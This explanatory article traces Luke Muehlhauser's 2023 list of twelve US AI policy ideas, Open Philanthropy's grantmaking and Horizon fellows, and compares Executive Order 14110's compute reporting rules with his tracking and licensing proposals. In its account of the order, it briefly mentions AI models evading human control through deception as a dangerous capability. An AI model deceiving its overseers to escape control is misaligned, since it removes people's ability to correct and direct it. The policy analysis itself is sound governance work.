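# US AI policy ideas from Open Philanthropy's governance staff in 2023, and what became of them

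## The April 2023 post and its twelve ideas

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* is a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, published on April 17, 2023, on the website of Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic organization where he then led grantmaking on AI governance. It lists twelve measures by which the US government might lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, including licenses for companies that develop the most powerful systems, a system for tracking advanced chips and a duty to report accidents. Measures that resemble several of the twelve later appeared in executive orders, bills in Congress and state laws. Open Philanthropy was by then a major funder of AI policy work in Washington, and some critics held that its money was steering the government. The resemblance alone does not show that the list, its author or the organization's grantees influenced the later measures.

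### The author and the occasion

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants in many fields, including global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley before joining in 2015, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. By October 2023 he was senior program officer for AI governance and policy, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He still leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, but Caleb Watney took over the US policy grants in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving.

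The list marked a change in what Muehlhauser was willing to recommend. In late 2020, he had explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* why his team had no such list. The team wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", which he defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. For that it needed intermediate goals, such as particular policies, and he found it hard to name any that would clearly help. One of his examples was tighter regulation, which might reduce catastrophic risks or might raise them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether a campaign would do more good than harm even if it succeeded.

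A calculation in his footnotes shows why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. To add sign uncertainty to his example, suppose the grant has a 40% chance of no effect, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, and the same 40% chance of benefit. The expected value falls to 20 units, and the cost of each unit doubles to $50,000. A funder with a fixed standard for benefit per dollar will turn down many such grants.

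Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed by April 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, and many people were asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances. In a paragraph added a day after publication, he said that the US generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he thought ambitious regulation was warranted, given that half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He did not say what had settled his earlier doubts about whether such policies would help or hurt, and he still thought any of the measures might do harm. The list is best read as a change in his guesses, for which he gave little of the reasoning.

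### The terms and the list

Most of the ideas concern frontier models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems at or near the frontier of capabilities, and gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as examples. Newer models have since overtaken all three, which illustrates a difficulty for lawmakers, who need to write a fixed test into statute even though the frontier moves.

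The usual test is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A rule applies to models above a set threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set one at 10^26 operations. Muehlhauser suggested a threshold of as much compute as $1 billion could buy in April 2023. He also offered a test based on how general and capable a model is, but called the compute test simpler. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities become clear only afterwards. However, compute measures the size of the effort, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

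Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an API, a programming interface. This does not fully protect the model, because a customer can collect its answers and use them to train a smaller model that performs about as well. Muehlhauser's first idea therefore covers some API access as well as exports.

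Under a reporting requirement, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, a developer must tell the government what it is doing but can carry on, whereas a license makes it wait for permission, which the government can refuse or make conditional. Muehlhauser's ideas 3 and 4 combine tracking with a license, so a law that only requires reports would cover the tracking but not the licensing.

He put the ideas in no particular order. The numbers in the table are his.

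| No. | Idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | Control the export of frontier models to anyone, and restrict some access to them through APIs. |
| 2 | Require security features on cutting-edge chips, which could verify compliance, monitor activity or limit use. |
| 3 | Track cutting-edge chips, and require a license to bring large numbers of them together. |
| 4 | Track the development of frontier models, and require a license for it. |
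| 5 | Require especially strict cyber, physical and personnel security for frontier models, including during training. |
| 6 | Require especially strict safety tests of frontier models, some of them by an independent auditor. |
| 7 | Fund specific kinds of research on alignment, interpretability and model evaluation. |
| 8 | Fund research on defensive information security. |
| 9 | Create a narrow antitrust exemption for work between companies on AI safety and security. |
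| 10 | Require reports of certain AI incidents. |
| 11 | Clarify when AI developers are liable for concrete harms. |
| 12 | Create means to shut down large compute clusters and training runs quickly. |

The security features in idea 2 are also called on-chip controls. Manufacturers could add some to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. Designers could build others into the silicon of future chips, where they would be harder to tamper with. One option was to limit interconnects, the links through which chips exchange data, because chips with slow links are less useful for training a large model together.

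Idea 7 was government funding for research on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what their designers intend), interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside them) and evaluation (testing what they can do). Muehlhauser warned that this funding could backfire if the government defined these subjects loosely, because AI capabilities might then advance faster than the methods for controlling them.

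He modeled his incident reporting idea on the reporting of aviation incidents and data breaches. Companies would report near misses as well as actual harm, and a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. On liability, he singled out clear physical or financial harms, including those resulting from careless security, and wanted any new framework to address models that carry out actions. For emergencies, he suggested that data centers have a power switch with no network connection, which as far as he knew most lacked. He cited a fire that destroyed a data center in Strasbourg, where the lack of such a switch had made matters worse.

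### How the ideas depend on one another

Several of the twelve would work poorly alone. The clearest example is licensing, which depends on tracking chips. Training a frontier model at a reasonable cost takes many advanced chips working together. If the government licenses models but has no record of who holds the chips, a developer can train on an undeclared cluster, and officials have nothing to check its statements against. With a record, they can ask a company that bought thousands of chips where they are. Muehlhauser wrote that without such tracking, undeclared compute could make other parts of the system moot.

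Muehlhauser made a similar point about idea 4. He considered the security rules in idea 5 hard to implement unless developers also needed a license, because the government can hardly enforce rules during a training run it does not know about. This link is looser than the first, because a reporting requirement would also solve much of the problem he described by telling officials who is training what. A license adds the power to stop a developer with poor security before it starts training. He treated tracking and licensing as one measure and did not say how much of the benefit would remain with tracking alone.

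On-chip controls could verify that a company obeys both export controls and domestic regulations. They could also help with emergency shutdown, although he noted that a cyberattack could interrupt a remote mechanism, which is a reason to have the power switch too. Export controls on models also need security, because a ban on sending weights abroad does little against someone who steals them. The antitrust exemption, incident reports and liability rules are more self-contained, so a legislature could pass any of them without first setting up a licensing system.

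### A personal list on an official website

Muehlhauser placed his caveats ahead of the ideas. He called his opinions tentative and said that further analysis or new developments might easily change them. He wrote that none of the options had received enough scrutiny, and that they could do more harm than good in practice even if his general view of the risk was right. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a government to implement immediately, though experts had begun to draft details for most. None of the ideas was original to him, and each had many supporters and many opponents among experts. He wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

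The list also rests on a premise that many people in AI policy reject. Muehlhauser considered an existential threat from AI plausible and urgent, though he claimed less certainty about it than a recent opinion piece in TIME. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on such dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that existing systems already cause. Someone who shares her view could still favor incident reports or clearer liability, but would have much less reason to want licenses or emergency switches.

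Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas were his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. The economist Tyler Cowen, a prominent critic, reprinted them in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* and began by noting that Muehlhauser was not speaking for Open Philanthropy in any official capacity. Muehlhauser made the same distinction much later, under his forum name lukeprog, while discussing how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the view was his own, "since no single institutional view exists".

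The confusion is understandable, though, because the post appeared on the organization's website. The list was personal, but its author ran the relevant grants and so had unusual means to act on it. The post ended with a form where people could offer skills, contacts or money to help develop or promote the ideas, and some other Open Philanthropy employees could see the answers. Determining whether the list guided the grants requires checking the grant records, because the disclaimer is not enough to tell.

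Muehlhauser also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, a leading AI developer that would have been subject to several of the proposed rules. He owned no shares in the company and received no pay from it. He was one of four board members in October 2023, and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Politico that he had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, did have a financial interest. He had joined a $124 million investment round in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. The connection mattered to critics who argued that licenses would favor large firms. Muehlhauser later gave up the seat to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

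Cowen could accept some of the ideas if the government applied them liberally, but numbers 3 to 6 had too little detail for him to tell how strict the standard would be or who would make the decision. He saw in idea 2 "a proposal for a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and expected it to drive activity underground. The text concerns only cutting-edge chips, so his reading goes too far, but Muehlhauser did propose monitoring and remote shutdown, and a fixed threshold would cover more ordinary machines as chips improved. Cowen also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm, which is how he understood idea 11.

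### What Muehlhauser left out

A long footnote covers five kinds of policy that Muehlhauser left out on purpose. The first was export controls on hardware. The US had already imposed major controls in October 2022 on advanced chips and the machines that make them. He saw advantages and drawbacks in these controls, but thought they might be a necessary complement to his own ideas. The controls on chipmaking machines help preserve a single supply chain for advanced chips, which makes it easier for a government to get security features onto all of them.

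By April 2023, Muehlhauser weakly expected subsidies for chip factories and AI research to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. A year earlier he had weakly favored them. Skilled immigration was a possible exception, since it moves talent between countries rather than creating more of it, but he was unsure even about that, because the same people might speed up AI more in the US than elsewhere. His doubts partly answer Cowen, who asked why he proposed so many regulations but didn't target government subsidies, though Muehlhauser did not propose ending any subsidies.

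He also left out rules whose only benefit is to slow AI down. His example was a law that would deny AI developers the "fair use" defense in copyright when they train language models on other people's work. Such a law might buy time, but he preferred measures that also reduce the risks directly. He thought the most dangerous period was still to come, and that being able to slow AI then mattered more than slowing it in 2023. Chip tracking and shutdown mechanisms would create that ability, while a copyright rule might do little to help.

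He thought the world would need global regulation, but had seen no proposal for a new treaty or international body that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He suggested instead that the US act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with the chip controls. He also left out a national research cloud, a public supply of computing power for researchers. He guessed that it would speed up AI research overall and increase the number of people able to train dangerously large models, though much would depend on the details.

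### Where the ideas came from

Some of the ideas were at least five years old. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage and colleagues, came out of a workshop where participants discussed security features for chips made for AI. One possibility was hardware that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off a chip without first deleting the original. They also wanted hardware-level access restrictions and audits. Idea 2 is similar, except that Muehlhauser wanted the government to require such features.

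A more immediate predecessor was a survey that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker sent it to 229 people whom they considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist viewpoint, which gives great weight to the far future. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (Aird and Räuker 2023) reports 107 replies, a response rate of 47%. Among other things, they asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, meaning goals more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. The comparable goal they gave from global health was "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines".

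The survey came out a month before Muehlhauser's post and addressed the gap he had described in 2020. He referred readers to it in a footnote but did not say that he had chosen his twelve from its 53. The respondents came from a small field with a shared outlook, so agreement among them would be much stronger evidence of what that field favored than of whether a policy would work.

Other lists were in circulation at the same time. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list that its compiler last updated in July 2023, includes Muehlhauser's post alongside proposals from the Future of Life Institute, his colleague Holden Karnofsky and several academic groups. It also includes earlier work on single ideas. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI development, and Hua and Belfield wrote that year about antitrust law and cooperation between AI developers. Villasenor considered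 product liability for AI harms in 2019, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, already kept a database of incidents. The reading list does not show which of these Muehlhauser had used, but it supports his statement that he was passing on ideas that others had proposed.

### Two standards of evidence

The ideas on the list were borrowed, which makes its influence harder to establish. A senator's aide who wanted a licensing rule in the summer of 2023 could have found the idea in half a dozen places. Showing that the list influenced a policy therefore takes more evidence than showing that the two are similar.

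A law, order or bill is a textual match if it contains what the 2023 list proposed, in whole or in part. Readers can check this by comparing the two texts. For example, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above its compute threshold, which matches the tracking half of idea 4 but not the licensing half.

A documented link is evidence that a named person or grantee carried an idea into a law, order or bill. It could be a draft, an email or a participant's account. An Open Philanthropy grant to a think tank is not enough, because it shows who paid for the staff but not what they proposed, to whom, or whether anyone in government used it.

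## Whether the list guided the grants

Open Philanthropy's published records contain little evidence that the 2023 list guided its grants, such as a grant that cites the list or a clear shift toward its ideas after April 2023. The organization had built much of its AI policy network before the list appeared, and afterwards it continued to fund mostly institutions, researchers and training. Some overlap between the list and the grants would be expected even if the list had no influence, because Muehlhauser was choosing AI governance grants both before and after he published it.

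### Grants that came before the list

The largest known grants came years before the list. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology think tank, before it launched in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, began in 2017. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

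The post was published in April 2023, too late to have led to any of these grants. The grants may have influenced the list, though, because Muehlhauser took all twelve ideas from other people, some of whom may have been grantees.

The early program was broad. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance, and estimated that 22 of them were more than 90% for that purpose. The recipients included the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He funded research on how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, and training and advice for governments. He was also open to funding advocacy for goals he had come to favor, such as making people more aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will work as intended.

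He already wanted to influence legislation in 2020, and he opened that year's account with a case where philanthropy had done so. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. Carter then stayed behind with Senate aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. A similarly documented link would be needed for the 2023 list.

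### The form and the request for proposals

The form at the end of Muehlhauser's post gave readers a direct way to reach people who handled grants, and their answers could have led to grants. But the form did not offer money, and Good Ventures' descriptions of later grants to two prominent AI policy groups mention neither the form nor the list. Open Philanthropy told its newsletter readers in 2023 that the list contained policies Muehlhauser believed could reduce existential risk, but it did not adopt those policies as its own goals.

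A more formal invitation came fifteen months after the list, on July 17, 2024, when Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy posted *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (request for proposals). Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered six areas: technical AI governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. In the policy area, the organization wanted proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement, a level of detail Muehlhauser had said his own ideas lacked.

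The request linked to three documents for examples of policies that "seem like they might be valuable", but it did not name them, because each link was just the word "here". A later version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, had two such links. The wording therefore does not show whether the 2023 list was among the examples. Even if it was, the endorsement was weak, since Open Philanthropy recommended only "some of" the policies in those documents and added that they typically needed more development and debate.

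The subjects overlap considerably with the list. Open Philanthropy asked for work on compute governance, model evaluations, cybersecurity for model weights, incident reporting, outside audits, liability and antitrust, which bear on ideas 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11. Its example studies included *Secure, Governable Chips*. It did not name licenses, export controls on models or emergency shutdown. It gave international governance its own category, although Muehlhauser had left treaties and new international bodies off his list.

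Applicants did not have to agree with any of the ideas on the list. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for research arguing that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise" to implement, and it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its AI staff. The request could have produced either a detailed licensing bill or a detailed case against one.

### Grants in the months around April 2023

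If the list changed the direction of the grants, those made before and after it should differ. The table sorts 16 published grants from November 2022 to October 2023 by their main purpose. Most appear in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which gives the month of each award but not the day. April 2023 has its own column because those grants could have come before or after the list. The table omits private grants for technical research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation, because idea 7 was for the government to fund such work.

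| Main purpose | November 2022 to March 2023 | April 2023 | May to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the twelve ideas | 1 grant, $0.1 million | 1 grant, $5.0 million | None |
| Talent | None | 1 grant, $0.3 million | None |
| General support | 1 grant, $5.2 million | 2 grants, $10.9 million | 2 grants, $4.9 million |
| RAND's work on emerging technology | None | 1 grant, $5.5 million | 1 grant, $10.5 million |
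| Research, forecasting, events and communications | 2 grants, $0.3 million | 3 grants, $3.5 million | 1 grant, $0.3 million |
| Total | 4 grants, $5.6 million | 8 grants, $25.2 million | 4 grants, $15.7 million |

Only two of the 16 grants funded something close to one of the twelve ideas, and neither was made after April. In February 2023 Good Ventures gave $100,000 for the AI Incident Database, which resembles idea 10 except that companies don't have to report to it. In April it gave $5 million to the National Science Foundation to co-fund a federal research program on the safety of learning systems, which fits idea 7. Arrangements for a grant like that probably began before the list appeared.

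About four fifths of the $46.5 million went to general support and to RAND, a large policy research organization. According to Good Ventures, the biggest general support grant was $6.9 million in April for Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $3 million the following month. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* describes this grant as general support for an organization that does research and develops a talent pipeline for the field. GovAI had also received a grant in December 2021, so this one continued an existing relationship.

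The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does advocacy as well as research, received $4 million in April, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*. In October, Good Ventures gave it a $1.9 million "exit grant", enough for about one more year of operations. Six months after the list came out, Open Philanthropy was thus ending its support for one of the better-known groups that promoted action on AI risk. The published description of the grant gives no reason.

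The last row of purposes covers several kinds of work, including $3 million for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which also served biosecurity, and two smaller grants to Rethink Priorities for AI governance research and a workshop. The only later grant in that row was $288,000 for a center that connects journalists with AI safety experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

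These figures are too uneven to measure a trend. They cover April 2023 well, the months around it only in part, and most of 2022 and early 2024 not at all. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, but the table omits this sum because the month is unclear. Including it would raise the talent total from $0.3 million to $12.1 million, more than twice the amount for particular ideas.

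Two small grants of uncertain date would slightly strengthen the case that the list guided the grants, if they came after it. Open Philanthropy recommended $223,000 for Lee Foster to build a database of attempts to misuse language models, which bears on idea 10. It also recommended $19,783 for legal research on AI governance by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written about liability for AI harms, the subject of idea 11. Both grants paid for research or data, and someone would still have had to draft and promote any new legal duty.

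General support is harder to interpret because the grant record doesn't show how the recipient spent the money. GovAI could have used its $3 million for licensing proposals, unrelated research or training. The published amounts can also change later, as GovAI's did in July 2024.

These records omit some spending because Open Philanthropy typically does not publish pages about work it buys from contractors. It made an exception for a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities, recommended by March 2022. Open Philanthropy believed the research "may help inform our AI policy grantmaking strategy". The staff were therefore paying for advice on what to fund at least a year before the list came out, and that advice could have shaped both the list and the grants.

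By 2024 Open Philanthropy was also advising more than 20 other philanthropists on grants. They turned down most of its suggestions, but would probably give over $50 million that year to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In an online discussion late that year, a critic guessed that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of all the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was wrong, including for his own team. If he was right, Good Ventures' records may be a poor guide to AI policy grants in particular.

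### What Muehlhauser said his team funds

In the same discussion, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time directly advocating specific policies. They paid a wide range of people to develop, debate and promote ideas. Those people often disagreed, and some promoted nearly opposite policies. He said most of the AI risk money had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge because his team was still very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them.

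The grants broadly fit this description. Epoch, his own example of basic knowledge, received the largest AI grant of April 2023. There is also evidence that grantees disagreed with one another. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, describes two studies of whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind both studies.

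But a funder can have policy preferences even if its grantees disagree about the facts. Muehlhauser wrote in the same statement that frontier AI companies needed substantial regulation, and that he had directed money to groups that regularly promoted policies nearly all those companies seemed to oppose. His claim was about how the staff spent their time, so policy preferences could still have influenced whom they funded.

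Open Philanthropy's job advertisements suggest a more active role. While the request for proposals was open, it sought one or two advisors for its "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy work". The advisors would build coalitions and steer money to promising projects, on an eleven-person team that aimed to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One version of the advertisement listed transparency, security standards, testing requirements and government capacity as possible starting points. The security and testing goals closely resemble ideas 5 and 6.

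Another version of the job posting, Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, said the job was not a research position. It again listed security standards but replaced testing requirements with evaluations for national security risks. The organization expected these priorities to change with the technology and the politics. By then it had policy goals and wanted staff to advance them, which qualifies Muehlhauser's account of a team that left advocacy almost entirely to others. The list of goals was also shorter and milder than his 2023 list and did not mention licenses.

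### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Politico made the strongest case, in October 2023, that Open Philanthropy's money reached the people who write AI laws. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law. Horizon paid these fellows with money from Open Philanthropy, which said on its website that the work would include "drafting legislation".

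Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. His objection applies even if nobody gives the fellows orders, because a funder can affect legislation by choosing which kind of expert a senator gets for free, especially when few congressional staff know much about AI.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was separate. Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but Levine said even then Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the program did not pursue particular policy goals, test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct anyone to a particular office.

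A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 partly undercuts these replies. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the organization's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that candidates did not need to share any particular worldview.

The congressional offices also played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories. Muehlhauser had come to doubt that policy. These offices had reason to minimize the role of outside money, but this last example is hard to reconcile with fellows carrying out his agenda.

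The program has grown since then. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted another, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do.

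Muehlhauser deliberately left hardware export controls off the 2023 list, so even a proven role in these cases would be little evidence of the list's influence. The reporting on Horizon shows that Open Philanthropy paid for people with access to lawmakers and that some of them worked on AI policy, but it does not identify a fellow who got one of the twelve ideas into a bill.

### The complaint about too little advocacy

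Politico's sources thought that Open Philanthropy had too much influence on Washington. Some advocates of AI regulation have the opposite complaint, that funders paid for a great deal of research but for hardly anyone to promote the results. A writer from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that drafted a model AI bill, estimated in 2025 that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. He called many proposals "orphaned" because nobody was showing them to people with the power to adopt them.

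His examples, which overlap with the 2023 list, include an antitrust waiver for cooperation on safety, stricter liability, monitoring of large computing clusters, and federal money earmarked for safety research. He said nobody had drafted a sample waiver letter for the Justice Department to sign. Researchers had estimated how often inspectors would need to visit the clusters, but had not settled who would do the inspections or what the penalties would be. He argued that busy legislators are more likely to take up a bill that is already written than a paper that weighs several options.

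He worked for an advocacy group, so he had an interest in funders paying for more advocacy. He also criticized the whole field, not just Open Philanthropy. Still, if he was right that several of these ideas lacked even a draft two years after the list appeared, it is hard to believe the list served as a spending plan. A funder following the list would presumably have paid someone to write a document as short as the antitrust waiver.

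Tax law explains part of the imbalance. Most research money comes from charitable donations, which can pay for only a limited amount of lobbying. Charities may still publish research that favors a particular policy, and Open Philanthropy could also give general support to 501(c)(4) organizations, nonprofits that can lobby much more freely. It did fund some work closer to politics. It later gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes AI issues and develops policy, and $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute for papers, roundtables and policy briefings.

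Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, so he recommended such projects to other donors. He thought the main shortage was of promising projects, not money. His critics replied that the funder's known preferences discouraged people from starting them. Both explanations concern which organizations could get support, and the 2023 list has no bearing on that.

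### The strategy since 2025

Open Philanthropy set out a general strategy for AI in 2025, shortly before it became Coefficient Giving. Berger and Oehlsen divided the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what frontier models can do before many people use them, mainly through evaluations, forecasts and reporting. Safeguards include technical methods for controlling AI as well as company policies and laws. Capacity means training more people and building more organizations to work on both.

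Berger and Oehlsen named two legislative proposals they found valuable: California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Both would require large developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. Berger and Oehlsen wanted regulation to be proportionate to the danger, and were typically skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. They often considered proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. Muehlhauser's list reflects similar priorities.

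The resemblance is clearest for ideas 5 and 6, on security and testing, and for the tracking half of idea 4. It is weaker elsewhere, since Berger and Oehlsen did not mention licenses, chip tracking, on-chip controls, liability, an antitrust exemption or emergency shutdown. They did include research on international institutions, and they gave much more attention to talent than Muehlhauser did in his list, which covered only government measures.

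On January 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed the request for proposals that Open Philanthropy had opened in 2024. It expected its total giving for AI governance to grow that year, but wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves and less on applications. This gives the staff's own views on policy more weight in funding decisions, but Muehlhauser no longer leads the US policy grants.

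## Compute reporting in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, six months after Muehlhauser published his list. Part of the order resembles ideas 3 and 4 on the list, which were to track and license frontier models and large groups of chips. There is good evidence that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, helped write that part of the order.

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from developers of powerful models, owners of large computing clusters, and cloud companies with foreign customers.

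### Who had to report, and on what

A company had to report if it was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model.

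The company had to give the government ongoing reports on its current and planned training, its security measures, and who owned and held the model weights. The reports also had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws.

The rule for clusters required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, including individuals, to report its existence, location and computing power. A cloud company that never trained its own model would still have had to report its clusters.

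Cloud services needed separate rules because a foreign developer can rent American chips without importing any. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to send the same information to the provider, which would pass it on to Commerce.

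A second set of regulations, due within 180 days, would make those resellers verify who their foreign customers were. The resellers would also have to keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. Commerce could exempt a provider's dealings with a particular reseller, for example if the reseller already followed good security practices.

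### The legal authority

Biden relied on two existing statutes. For domestic developers and cluster owners, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department already used it to survey companies in defense-related industries, and a requirement to report on AI training fits that practice more easily than a requirement to get a license would.

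Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for reporting on foreign cloud customers. The act lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, in this case one declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Congress had not voted on AI reporting under either statute, so a later president could drop the requirements without its approval.

### The thresholds

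A definition based on capabilities is hard to apply before a model is trained, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied default thresholds that would apply until it did.

| Subject of the report | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
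| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |
| Foreign customers' training runs | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the threshold above |

The thresholds for models apply to the total number of operations in a training run, while the threshold for clusters applies to speed, in operations per second. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the one for models in general, presumably because models of DNA or proteins can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

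Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster at the threshold would need about 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and would reach the threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes.

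A cluster half that size would have been exempt from reporting but could have finished the same run in 58 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have taken about 290 days. Many exempt clusters could therefore have trained a model that had to be reported. The developer would still have had to report the model, but officials would have had no separate record of the cluster to check the report against.

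The gap was wider for foreign customers because the default rule applied only if both the model and the cluster were large enough. The rule would not have covered a foreign company that rented 50,000 chips for 58 days. Commerce would probably also have found it harder to get a report from that company than from an American one.

### Comparison with ideas 3 and 4

| The 2023 list | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|
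| Idea 3: track stocks and flows of cutting-edge chips | Owners report clusters of roughly 100,000 chips or more, but not smaller holdings or sales |
| Idea 3: require a license to bring large numbers of chips together | Owners report the cluster and need no permission |
| Idea 4: track the development of frontier models | Developers report current and planned training |
| Idea 4: require a license to develop frontier models | Developers need no permission |

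The order matches idea 3 only loosely, even on tracking. Muehlhauser wanted the government to track every chip above a certain capability, and suggested using the cutoff in the October 2022 export controls. Under the order, a company could buy 100,000 chips, spread them over ten data centers and report none of them as a cluster. Section 4.2 also did not require anyone to report chip sales.

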